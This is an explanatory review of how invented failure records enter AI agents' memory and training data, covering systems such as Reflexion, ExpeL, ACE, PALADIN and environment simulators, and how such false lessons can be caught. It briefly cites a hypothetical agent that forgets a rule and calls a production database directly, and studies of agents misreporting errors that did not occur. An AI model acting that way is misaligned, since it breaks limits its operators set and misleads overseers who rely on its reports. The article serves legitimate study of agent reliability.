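# Invented failures in AI agents' training data and memory: how false lessons arise, spread and can be caught

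## How agents learn from written accounts of failure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the response and choosing the next call. Developers use agents to write software, operate websites and handle office work. To make agents more reliable, developers often give them written accounts of failure, which describe what went wrong in an earlier attempt, why, and what to do instead. Many of these accounts are based on real attempts, but a language model can also invent a plausible failure, along with its cause and remedy. An agent that later reads the account has no direct way to tell whether the failure happened.

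Whatever the agent acts on is its environment, such as a file system, a website or a set of apps. The step-by-step record of the agent's actions and the responses it received is a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, describe each step with one formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ; θ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, I is the standing instructions, oₜ is the latest observation and mₜ is any text the system has retrieved from memory. The policy π maps I, oₜ and mₜ to an action, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An account of failure can change later behaviour through mₜ or θ.

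### Memory and fine-tuning

Agents can learn from written accounts of failure through memory or fine-tuning. Memory (mₜ) is stored text that the system puts into the agent's prompt on later tasks, while the weights (θ) stay fixed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, the assistant retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples.

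Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, chose memory because fine-tuning is expensive, can weaken a model on other tasks, and requires access to weights that the makers of the strongest models keep private. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, add that people can read stored text and delete entries they find to be wrong. A bad lesson is much harder to find in the weights. But a model may not act on what it reads. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent Claude Code that the model treats stored notes as context and may not follow them strictly.

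*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned several open models on more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80% of which contained a tool failure and a recovery. Its training objective adds the usual next-token prediction penalty on successful trajectories to the same penalty applied only to tokens that follow a "Recovery:" tag. A multiplier λ on the second term sets how much extra weight those corrective steps carry. *AgentHER* (2026) keeps the failed run as it is and has a model write a new goal that the run did achieve, so that the failure becomes a training example of success. The new goal counts as valid only if the run's observations support every factual claim in it and two language-model judges accept the match between the goal and the run.

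### Three memory designs and a product

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest of the designs. An Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a third model reads the trajectory and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, called a reflection. The system adds the reflection to the prompt before the next attempt at the same task. In AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, the Evaluator can be a hand-written rule that triggers a reflection if the agent has repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or has taken more than 30 actions. With this rule and a memory of only the last three reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of retries. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements the same design with the same limit of three.

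Unlike Reflexion, whose notes serve one task, ExpeL carries lessons across tasks as short rules such as "do not do X because Y". The agent first collects successes and failures on training tasks, using Reflexion-style retries. A language model then compares a failed and a successful run of the same task, or reviews several successes on different tasks, and edits a shared list of rules using the operations ADD, EDIT, UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE. Each new rule starts with a score of two, gains a point when the model upvotes or edits it, loses one when the model downvotes it, and drops off the list at zero. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list and examples of successful runs on similar tasks. The prompt for writing rules includes instructions to keep them general and not to mention the trials, so a finished rule has no pointer back to the run that produced it.

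A model can check its remedy against a successful run of the same task, but later systems sometimes work without one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) prints a prompt that shows a model failed trajectories from similar tasks and asks for "avoidance rules". The model writes these rules even when no successful run is available.

Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, builds a growing playbook of lessons. A Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the trajectories, and a Curator turns those lessons into short bullets. Each bullet has an identifier and two counters that record how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful, and ordinary code merges new bullets into the playbook. Using bullets is meant to avoid a problem the team saw when a model rewrote its whole memory at every step. In one case, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell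 from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps such as email and music, ACE's offline version raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see correct answers, and to 57.2% when it could see only how the code had run. The second result is encouraging for learning from real runs, because whether code executes is a clear signal. On a financial labelling task with no such signal and no correct answers, online ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

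Two further findings are reasons for caution about all these designs. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports that agents often misread their own failures. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that removing failure lessons from an evolving playbook improved performance.

Commercial agents now write notes of this kind between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a research preview feature that reviews past sessions for patterns, including "recurring mistakes". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. The transcripts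 come from real sessions, but the documentation mentions no step that reruns a task to check an explanation.

### The four parts of a failure record

A written account of failure, or failure record, has four parts: situation, error, cause and repair. Each part is a separate claim, and a different observation would confirm each one.

| Part | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The agent has to attach a 40 MB PDF to a ticket in a company's issue tracker. | The trajectory shows the file size and the open ticket before the upload call. |
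| Error | The upload call returns "upload failed". | The log contains that response, and the ticket has no attachment afterwards. |
| Cause | The tracker rejects files over 25 MB. | The original file fails again, and a smaller version goes through with nothing else changed. |
| Repair | Compress the PDF and upload it again. | The agent does this from the failed state, and the ticket then holds a complete file that opens. |

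The test in the third row is an executed counterfactual, a rerun with one thing changed. It takes the most work of the four and is the easiest to skip, because a working repair can be mistaken for proof of the cause. If the tracker's server was down for a minute, the agent would compress the file, try again and succeed, and the record would give the cause as a size limit that does not exist. Later agents would then needlessly reduce the quality of every large PDF.

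The error itself also needs checking. A tool can return "success" with an empty file. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how agents handle such faults by injecting faults into tools across 1,920 trials with six models. Agents noticed that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when the tool reported its error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An agent's record of its own run can therefore miss a real error or describe one that did not occur, which is why the table lists the state of the ticket as well as the log.

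### A scale of grounding

A claim in a failure record is grounded if evidence from a real run, such as an error message or a test result, supports it. Failure records fall on a rough scale from entirely real to entirely invented.

1. An observed failure with a tested cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) comes close to this. The system explains an agent's failure, then runs the same agent on test tasks to see whether the explained error recurs. Across 22 agent configurations it collected 1,244 explained failures. Recurrence is weaker evidence than an executed counterfactual, since the error can come back for some reason other than the one given.

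2. An observed failure with a guessed cause. In one of Shinn and colleagues' AlfWorld runs, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, went to desk 2, and tried in vain to switch the lamp on from there. Its reflection blamed the order of search: it should have looked for the lamp first. On the next attempt the agent again took the mug first, but it stayed at desk 1, and the lamp came on. The reflection had also noted where the lamp was, which may be the part that helped.

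3. A synthetic task, really executed. In Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *PREPING*, one model makes up practice tasks for an environment, a second attempts them there, and a third acts as validator, deciding which trajectories may enter memory. The task is made up, but the environment's responses are real.

4. A fault deliberately injected into a real run. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, injected tool errors while agents worked in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code, and then checked the resulting files and issues. This setup can test a repair directly. In one of the three main comparisons, recovery advice lowered success by 8.33 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder; missing outcomes left the other two inconclusive.

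5. A run inside an environment simulator, a language model that makes up the responses a real tool would give. Vuddanti and colleagues used GPT-5 in this way. A repair works there if GPT-5 writes a reply in which it works.

6. A failure invented outright. A model writes all four parts and no run takes place. Some entries in PALADIN's dictionary of recovery strategies come near this. The entry for authentication errors includes the tool response "Proxy credentials updated; connection succeeded", which reads as a script and not as a log. The team did draw its error types and remedies from developer forums, documentation and engineering blogs, so the kinds of failure have some basis in practice.

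The scale measures how much of the failure took place, but a lower position does not make every part of a record less certain. Someone who injects a timeout knows exactly what caused the error, whereas the agent with the desk lamp did not. It is less certain whether that timeout would occur in ordinary use, and how often. A single dataset can also span several positions. PALADIN, for example, took existing tasks, injected errors by rule, and used GPT-5 to write the recoveries and a simulator to supply the tool responses.

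### Why developers move down the scale

Observed failures are burdensome to collect. Choi and colleagues point out that either somebody has to design or solve tasks for each environment in advance, or users have to put up with the agent's early mistakes. In their comparison on AppWorld, a version of ACE that learned from users' tasks needed 58 tasks for its memory to cover as many tools as PREPING's had covered before the first user arrived.

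Some failures are also rare, and developers cannot wait for a server to break in every way an agent should be ready for. They can instead inject or simulate a failure, such as a rate-limit error or a truncated response, on demand. Vuddanti and colleagues complain that existing training pipelines use only successful trajectories, which leaves models with little practice at recovery.

Some failures are too dangerous to allow, even for the sake of learning from them. Du imagines an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes, loses the instruction "never call the production database directly", and then makes the call. An agent that had to learn this rule from its own experience would also have to make the call. Injecting a fault into an isolated copy of the system avoids the damage, and inventing a story about the failure also avoids the work of building the copy.

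A new environment has no history of failures to learn from. The easiest response is to have a model write guidance before anything has run. Choi and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which memory is written from tool documentation alone. It raised the average AppWorld score from 53.1% to 54.7%, while PREPING, which executes practice tasks, raised it to 70.2%. On BFCL v3, a benchmark of function calls, the documentation-only memory raised the score from 33.8% to 34.3%, and PREPING reached 53.1%. Running the tools accounts for only part of that gap. An agent that explored at random, with real tool responses but no tasks to aim at, reached 46.1% on BFCL v3 but did no better than the documentation-only memory on AppWorld.

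## How invented failures differ from real ones

A failure record has four parts: the situation, the error, the cause and the repair. After a real run, the trajectory supplies the situation and usually the error, so only the cause and the repair have to be guessed. A language model that invents a failure has to guess all four parts from general patterns in its training text, so they can be fully consistent with each other and still not match how the tool behaves.

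### Writing a failure that never happened

Suppose a developer wants to prepare an agent for the issue tracker in the earlier example before the agent has used it. The developer gives a model a short description of the tracker's tools and asks it for twenty plausible failures, each with advice on how to fix it.

The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on what tends to follow the text so far. Attachments are a common topic in software documentation, so in one of the twenty situations an agent has to attach a 40 MB PDF to a ticket. Forum posts about uploads often mention size limits, so the error becomes "upload failed: file too large". The cause is given as a 25 MB limit, a figure familiar from email services. The repair is to compress the file, because that is the usual advice for this error.

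The model never calls the tracker, so it is guessing at how the tracker behaves. The real limit might be 10 MB or 100 MB, or the tracker might accept the file and store an empty copy. Such guesses are often good because many tools behave alike. They are likely to be worst for unusual tools, where an agent would most need a warning.

The developer could instead name an error and ask the model to explain it. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, tried something similar with school mathematics. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a student's wrong answer, and asked it to write the reasoning of a confident seventh-grader who reaches that answer through one plausible mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 remain. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. The model set up x −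 3 + 5 = 12, found x = 10, then added 10 − 6 = 4, explaining that Julia had used 3 of her spoons. The only reason for that last step is to reach 4. The team calls this "correct-then-fudge" and gives such reasoning the lowest realism score, however well it reads. A model that knows how an upload should go could likewise tack a cause onto a requested error.

Training text also contains far more accounts of people having trouble with software than of agents having trouble. Few forum posts describe anything like the household agent that tried to switch on a lamp from the wrong desk. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related gap. When models wrote wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, the options were mathematically valid but often missed the errors that real students commonly make.

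### Why fluency is no evidence

When a person describes an upload failure in convincing detail, the detail is some evidence that the person has seen one. A language model can produce the same detail either way. The effect on a reader's confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent | true) ÷ P(fluent | false)

If the model writes fluently almost every time, the probability of a fluent record is close to 1 whether the failure is real or invented, so fluency barely changes the odds that the failure happened. The same applies to the record's parts, since a made-up error message has the format of a real one and a made-up repair has the tone of a support page. A precise figure such as 25 MB makes the claim easier to check, but no more likely to be right.

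Models can also invent a convincing error and cause when nothing has failed. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to judge small modules of Verilog, a language for describing hardware circuits, against a written specification. Each model judged 114 correct and 114 buggy modules, one at a time, and could not run the code. The models rejected a correct module 325 of the 1,368 times they judged one, and individual rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Some of their reasons misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others cited timing or reset requirements that were not in the specification.

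Mahmud also used model judges to examine the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and a human checked every explanation the judges marked as false. About 94% named the real defect. The rest were vague or described a defect that did not exist. For example, two models objected to a valid language construct in a module whose actual fault was its reset. The 94% figure is high, but these models had broken code to read, while a model that invents a failure outright has nothing comparable.

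### How errors in the four parts combine

Even a model that is usually right about each part will often get a whole record wrong. As an illustration, suppose each of the four parts is right 90% of the time, and an error in one part makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that the whole record is right is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About one record in three contains at least one mistake. Each part would have to be right about 97.4% of the time for 90% of records to have no mistakes.

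The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because one misunderstanding can shape all four parts. Suppose the tracker keeps every file uploaded to a ticket, but the model believes that a new upload replaces the old one. It could write a record in which a ticket already holds a signed contract (situation) and the contract disappears when the agent uploads an invoice (error). The record would say that the upload call overwrites existing attachments (cause) and that the agent should download the old file first and upload both together (repair). The four parts support each other, but the failure they describe cannot happen.

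Correlated errors of this sort can increase the share of flawless records while also producing many more records that are wrong in every part. With each part still right 90% of the time, the share of flawless records can range from 60%, if no record has more than one wrong part, to 90%, if the errors always fall in the same records. If the model misunderstands the tool in 8% of cases and then gets all four parts wrong, while its other errors remain independent, about 84% of records are flawless, compared with 66% when all errors are independent. But in a batch of 10,000, the number of records that are wrong in every part rises from about 1 to about 800. A reviewer who looks for contradictions between the parts would catch many of the scattered errors and very few of those 800.

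Good evidence from programming shows that a model's mistakes carry over from one piece of work to the next. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written, then had the models write tests for the same tasks. Tests written before any code existed caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a reason: a model shown buggy code can take the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it. A model writing the repair in a failure record is in roughly the same position, because it works from the wrong cause it has already written.

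Asking a second model is a limited check because models often make the same mistakes. On a set of questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Some agreement is unavoidable when a question offers only a few wrong options. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree on wrong answers more often when they come from the same developer, or when both are more accurate. Sampling one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. When Mahmud drew five verdicts per module from each of three models, all five were identical for 93–94% of modules, and taking the majority did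 not improve accuracy.

### What each wrong part does

The four parts do different kinds of damage when a later agent reads the record.

| Wrong part | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The ticket is in a "draft" state that the tracker does not have. | The record never applies, and takes up space in memory or training data. |
| Error | The record describes an error message, but the real tracker returns "success" and stores an empty file. | The agent watches for the wrong sign and misses the real failure. |
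| Cause | The tracker rejects files over 25 MB, when it has no such limit. | The agent avoids a perfectly good action, or degrades files for no reason. |
| Repair | Delete the ticket and create a new one. | An agent that follows the advice destroys the ticket's comments and history. |

When a record describes an impossible situation, its other mistakes are harmless as long as the record stays complete, because no agent will meet those conditions. If a system shortens the record to a general rule, as ExpeL does, the rule leaves out the conditions and the mistakes can do harm. "Do not upload files over 25 MB" would then apply to every ticket, including those in states that do exist.

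Wrong repairs can do the most damage in a single step, but they may also be easier to notice, because something visibly goes wrong. If an agent learns the wrong cause for a failure and therefore avoids a good action, no error appears, and the agent never finds out that the action would have worked.

### Invented bugs and real bugs

Software is the best place to compare invented failures with real ones, because a test can confirm that a bug exists. Researchers usually discard invented bugs that break nothing, so their results are more favorable than they would be for invented failures that were written down and never run. The discarded bugs can be numerous. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) had a model generate ten corrupted versions of each of 3,438 correct programs. Of the roughly 34,000 versions, 12,629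 were left after the researchers removed those that were duplicates, could not be parsed, differed too much from the original or still passed every test.

A plausible fault can also run without any noticeable effect. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) trained two language models on real Python bugs and had them write faults for OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. The faulty code ran in 77 of 79 trials, but only 44 showed an observable failure. A conventional rule-based tool did no better, with observable failures in 21 of 43 trials, so the problem is not limited to language models. Reading a fault is not enough to be sure that it will cause a failure.

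The kinds of failure that occurred also differed between methods. On 20 functions in OpenStack's compute service that all three methods had altered, the two models' faults crashed the service five and six times, and the rule-based faults crashed it once. The rule-based faults caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable, while the models' faults caused two and four. These are small counts from one system. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents tend to miss silent failures, so a collection of model-written faults with too few of them would leave out some of the most valuable practice.

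Researchers have measured whether invented bugs look real, whether they are as hard to deal with as real ones, and whether they are useful for training. A bug that meets one of these standards may not meet the others.

#### Looking real

Early invented bugs were sometimes easy to spot. Szalontai and colleagues point to bugs that GPT-4 wrote for DebugBench, an earlier benchmark, where a comment reads "Here is the bug" or a variable name mentions the bug. More than half of that benchmark's buggy Python programs, 832 of 1,414, could not be parsed.

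Later methods produce much more convincing failures. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) removed the body of a function or class from a working Python project, had a model rewrite it from the surrounding code and documentation, and kept the versions that failed at least one of the project's tests. The model was trying to write correct code, so its bugs were genuine mistakes. Eleven people with Python experience then judged whether bugs were real or synthetic. They were right in 55% of 377 answers, where guessing would give about 50%. They labelled 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones as real. Each bug came with a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have made the two groups seem more alike than they would from the code alone.

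In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 projects to train a model to turn fixed code back into buggy code. Three software engineers compared the model's bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of problems from open-source projects, and chose the bug in each pair that they would be more likely to meet in practice. In 55.9% of pairs, at least two of the three chose the invented bug. The figure was 61.2% for a second version, which first describes the bug in words.

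A perfect imitation would score 50% on that comparison. The invented bugs scored 61.2%, so the engineers found them more typical than bugs that had really occurred, judging by what they expected bugs to look like. An invented failure can likewise seem more typical than an observed one, since real failures are often strange.

Training on real fixes more clearly improved variety. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the trained model's usable bugs were unique, compared with 62% for a general model that Chen and colleagues only prompted to insert bugs. A developer who asks a model without this training for thousands of failures can expect many near-repeats.

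#### Being as hard as real

Mahmud's study compares how often reviewing models miss two kinds of bugs in the same 42 circuit designs. The first kind are mistakes that models made while trying to write correct code. The second are mutants, copies of correct code with a single rule-made change such as a swapped operator. Together, the 12 reviewing models missed 28 of 504 model-written bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a mutant's one altered symbol stands out, while a model's bug sits inside code that the model wrote to look right.

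The model-written bugs were observed failures of code-writing models, and fixed rules produced the mutants, so neither set was invented outright. The result is evidence against using small, deliberate changes as a substitute for real mistakes, but it doesn't directly measure how hard it would be to recognise an invented story about a failure.

Invented bugs can also be harder than the real ones they are meant to resemble. Four coding models fixed 70–97% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but only 32–48% of those from Chen and colleagues' basic system and 17–37% of those from the version that describes bugs in words. Chen and colleagues compare these results with DeepSWE, a set of new tasks designed by experts, where the same models succeeded 24–63% of the time. Hard tasks help distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but they may be hard for reasons that seldom come up in ordinary work.

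#### Being useful for training

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that hard bugs can make poor training data. The researchers had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 break working software in two ways. In one, they told it to introduce a subtle bug. In the other, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything else, and kept the attempts that accidentally broke an existing test.

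Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the deliberate bugs, 41.4% of the accidental ones, and 63.5% of bugs made by undoing human programmers' changes. Sonwane and colleagues had already trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs. They then trained it on about 1,200 more from a single source.

| Extra training data | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87% |
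| Deliberate bugs | 49.87% |
| Bugs from undoing human changes | 50.73% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.93% |

The deliberate bugs were hard and made no difference to the average score. Training on the accidental ones raised it by a modest two points. When the team gave a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model the same kind of training, its score fell from 41.13% to 40.40%. It rose only with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on the bugs itself.

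The prompt may have been part of the problem with the deliberate bugs. It suggested errors involving shared data and hidden changes of state, and most of the resulting bugs were of those kinds. The accidental bugs covered a range of types closer to that of real bugs, but the changes that introduced them touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

Pham and colleagues also found that harder bugs aren't necessarily better training material. An agent failed to repair 94% of the bugs their model made by rewriting whole classes, compared with 87% of those it made by rewriting single functions. But a model trained on repairs of the class-level bugs solved 9.67% of a 300-bug test, while one trained on repairs of the function-level bugs solved 12%. The difference is only seven bugs, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

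The training results favour mistakes that a model made unintentionally or learned to make from people's real mistakes. Szalontai and colleagues trained their bug-writing model on pairs of wrong and corrected programs that people had submitted to coding contests, and small models got better at fixing bugs after practising on its output. Failures written in response to a prompt for "plausible failures" are more like Sonwane and colleagues' deliberate bugs, except that no test confirms that something broke.

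### Imitating another agent's mistakes

An invented failure is most useful if the agent would actually fail that way. The model writing it therefore has to imitate the misunderstanding of another, often weaker, system and keep its own knowledge out of the story. Research on simulated students suggests that this is hard for models.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem. A simulated teacher then responded in one of three ways: by addressing the misconception behind the answer, by addressing a different misconception, or by saying only that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should change to the right answer mainly in the first case. The team measured this with a selective flip score:

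SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T is the share of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after feedback on the true misconception. F_M and F_G are the shares after mistaken and generic feedback. A score near 1 would mean that the student switches only after the relevant feedback, and a score near 0 means that any feedback works about as well.

The scores were close to 0. On one dataset, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after feedback about the wrong misconception, and 93% when the teacher said only that the answer was incorrect. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B switched less often (73%, 68% and 59%, in the same order) but was only slightly more selective. In general, the better a model was at solving the problems, the less selective it was.

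Several of the stronger models seemed to know which misconception to defend, although the prompt gave them the wrong answer without naming the belief behind it. In a further experiment, Do and colleagues asked the models to explain the wrong answer before the teacher responded. These stronger models gave coherent reasoning that matched the intended misconception, but abandoned it as soon as they received feedback.

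Ikram and colleagues found the same tendency towards the right answer without any teacher. They showed models a student's flawed reasoning with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. Adding examples to the prompt barely helped.

If the same tendency holds for agents, a strong model imitating a weaker one will write a believable mistake but recover from it too quickly. After the first "upload failed" message, the imagined agent checks the file size, finds that the PDF is too large and compresses it. A real agent may send the same file several more times. Shinn and colleagues needed a rule to detect when their household agent was repeating itself. Invented trajectories would then contain too little of the repetition that repair advice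 has to stop. This is an inference from mathematics tutoring, where the simulated students had no tools and a teacher gave the feedback, but it is a reason to doubt that a more capable model will necessarily invent more realistic failures.

Fine-tuning reduces the problem. Ikram and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to continue flawed reasoning, and it reached the student's wrong answer 70.2% of the time and the correct one 4.6% of the time. Do and colleagues raised the selective flip score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 0.555 on one dataset, though another model gained only 0.09 on a second dataset that divided misconceptions more finely. They generated their training examples with a model they had told when to give way and when to hold out. Such training can teach a model to stay wrong for longer, but to find out which mistakes a particular agent makes, a developer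 still has to observe its failures.

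## When a model also supplies the environment's responses

To collect an agent's own mistakes, a developer needs to let the agent act in an environment that responds to its actions. If no suitable environment exists, a second language model can act as an environment simulator and write the responses. The agent's mistakes are still real, but the simulator's responses are guesses about what those mistakes would cause.

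### How an environment simulator works

At each step, the simulator receives a description of the tools, the history of the run and the agent's latest action. It then writes a response that the tool might have returned. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, expresses this as a function:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment as the agent sees it at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and M is the simulator. The output ŝₜ₊₁ is a written prediction of the next state. Some simulators also output a verdict on whether the agent completed the task, which serves as the reward for reinforcement learning.

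A real tool keeps its state in a database or file system, but a simulator often has only the text in its prompt and has to make up whatever is missing. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, give an example from their system, Simia. When an airline's customer service agent looks up a passenger the simulator has no record of, the simulator invents an email address, a home address, a date of birth and a credit card. The conversation can continue with these details as long as later responses agree with them.

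In ToolEmu (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate tools, so they could test agents for dangerous behaviour without building each tool or putting real accounts at risk. Human reviewers then judged whether the failures were realistic. Newer systems also train agents on simulated responses, so a wrong response can change what an agent does later with real tools.

### How a false rejection becomes a lesson

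*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with working programs. One test call adds three wildlife sightings to a database. The real program accepts all three, but four models rejected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The models had the program's code in their prompts, and it contained neither rule.

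The test ends after one call, but suppose an agent in training had received the message about latitudes. It might round 38.75 to 39 and try again, and the simulator might accept the new value. The resulting failure record would look like this:

| Part | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| Situation | The agent has to add wildlife sightings to a database. |
| Error | The database returns "Invalid latitude: 38.75". |
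| Cause | The database accepts only whole-number latitudes. |
| Repair | Round each latitude and submit the sightings again. |

An agent that followed this advice with the real database could misplace sightings by up to about 55 kilometres. The database would accept the rounded values, so no error message would reveal the problem.

The record would also be hard to catch by reading the trajectory, which shows a rejected call, a change and a success. A rerun in the same simulator could also mislead. With the earlier rejection in its prompt, the simulator would probably reject 38.75 again to stay consistent, which would seem to confirm a rule that the real database does not have.

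### How accurately models simulate tools

EnvSimBench contains 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a login system and a mutual fund manager. For each call, a model receives the full state before the call (sₜ), the call itself (aₜ) and the code that carries it out (cₜ). It has to predict the tool's response (ôₜ) and a list of changes to the state (Δ̂ₜ):

(ôₜ, Δ̂ₜ) = f(sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

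Ordinary code applies the predicted changes and compares the result with the state the real program produced. The response has to match the real one exactly.

Liu and colleagues tested three American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and four Chinese ones (GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B). The table gives the range from the worst to the best model.

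| Type of call | Calls | Correct response | Correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
| Succeeds, changes nothing | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| Makes 1–2 changes | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| Makes 3–6 changes | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| Makes 7–12 changes | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

Many of the lowest response scores are due to formatting errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 often wrote the right message but left out the structure around it. The near-perfect state scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted no change would get the state right on all of those calls.

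Accuracy fell sharply once a call changed something. No model predicted the state correctly for more than 4% of calls with five changes. A larger test, with 100 calls for each number of changes, gave similar results, with accuracy of 53–81% for one change and 1–6% for five. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. But the number of changes is only a rough measure of difficulty. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar makes ten changes that all follow one pattern.

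Some of the errors were unavoidable because they involved values that a model cannot predict from the code, such as the exact time stored by a successful login check. But such values were involved in only 23–28% of the wrong states for calls with three or more changes. A more serious problem was leaving out new records, such as a log entry. When a call should have added something and the model got the state wrong, the addition was missing 68–79% of the time.

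An agent often has no way to notice these errors. On calls with five changes, four of the models gave exactly the right response in 73–90% of the cases where they got the state wrong. If a simulation continued from such a state, the agent could read that a login code had worked and find several steps later that it was not logged in. It would then record the failure as caused by the wrong step, or by its own actions.

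A second simulator would not always catch the mistake. Four models simulating a call to return borrowed equipment all gave the item the same plausible but wrong status. Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are right, as with the wrong answers about Colombian law.

The benchmark gives models the code and the correct state before every call, which makes the task easier than the one developers often face when they want a simulator because they have neither. The results therefore cannot show how well models simulate environments with unwritten rules, such as a website that blocks unusual activity without explaining why. Liu and colleagues say that such environments need separate validation. Each prediction also covers a single call, so the scores do not measure how errors build up over a run. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large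 Language Models* that research on the fidelity of synthetic environments is still limited.

### The case for training in simulation

These scores might suggest that training in a simulator would fail, but it can work well. Simia offers two kinds of evidence.

In the first case, which comes from fine-tuning, a model reads an example conversation and writes an entire new one, including the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' responses. Fixed rules repair badly formatted tool calls and remove conversations that use nonexistent tools, but nothing checks the responses against a real system. Li and colleagues produced 90,000 conversations about airlines and shops this way from about 5,000 examples. Training on them raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark, from 36.9% to 58.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4o.

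With equal amounts of data, simulated conversations were about as useful as the original examples on two groups of benchmarks and more useful on τ²-Bench, so quantity was not the only reason they helped. One plausible explanation is that much of the agent's job does not depend on the invented details. An agent can practise checking a refund policy, choosing the right tool and formatting the call even when the customer's credit card is invented.

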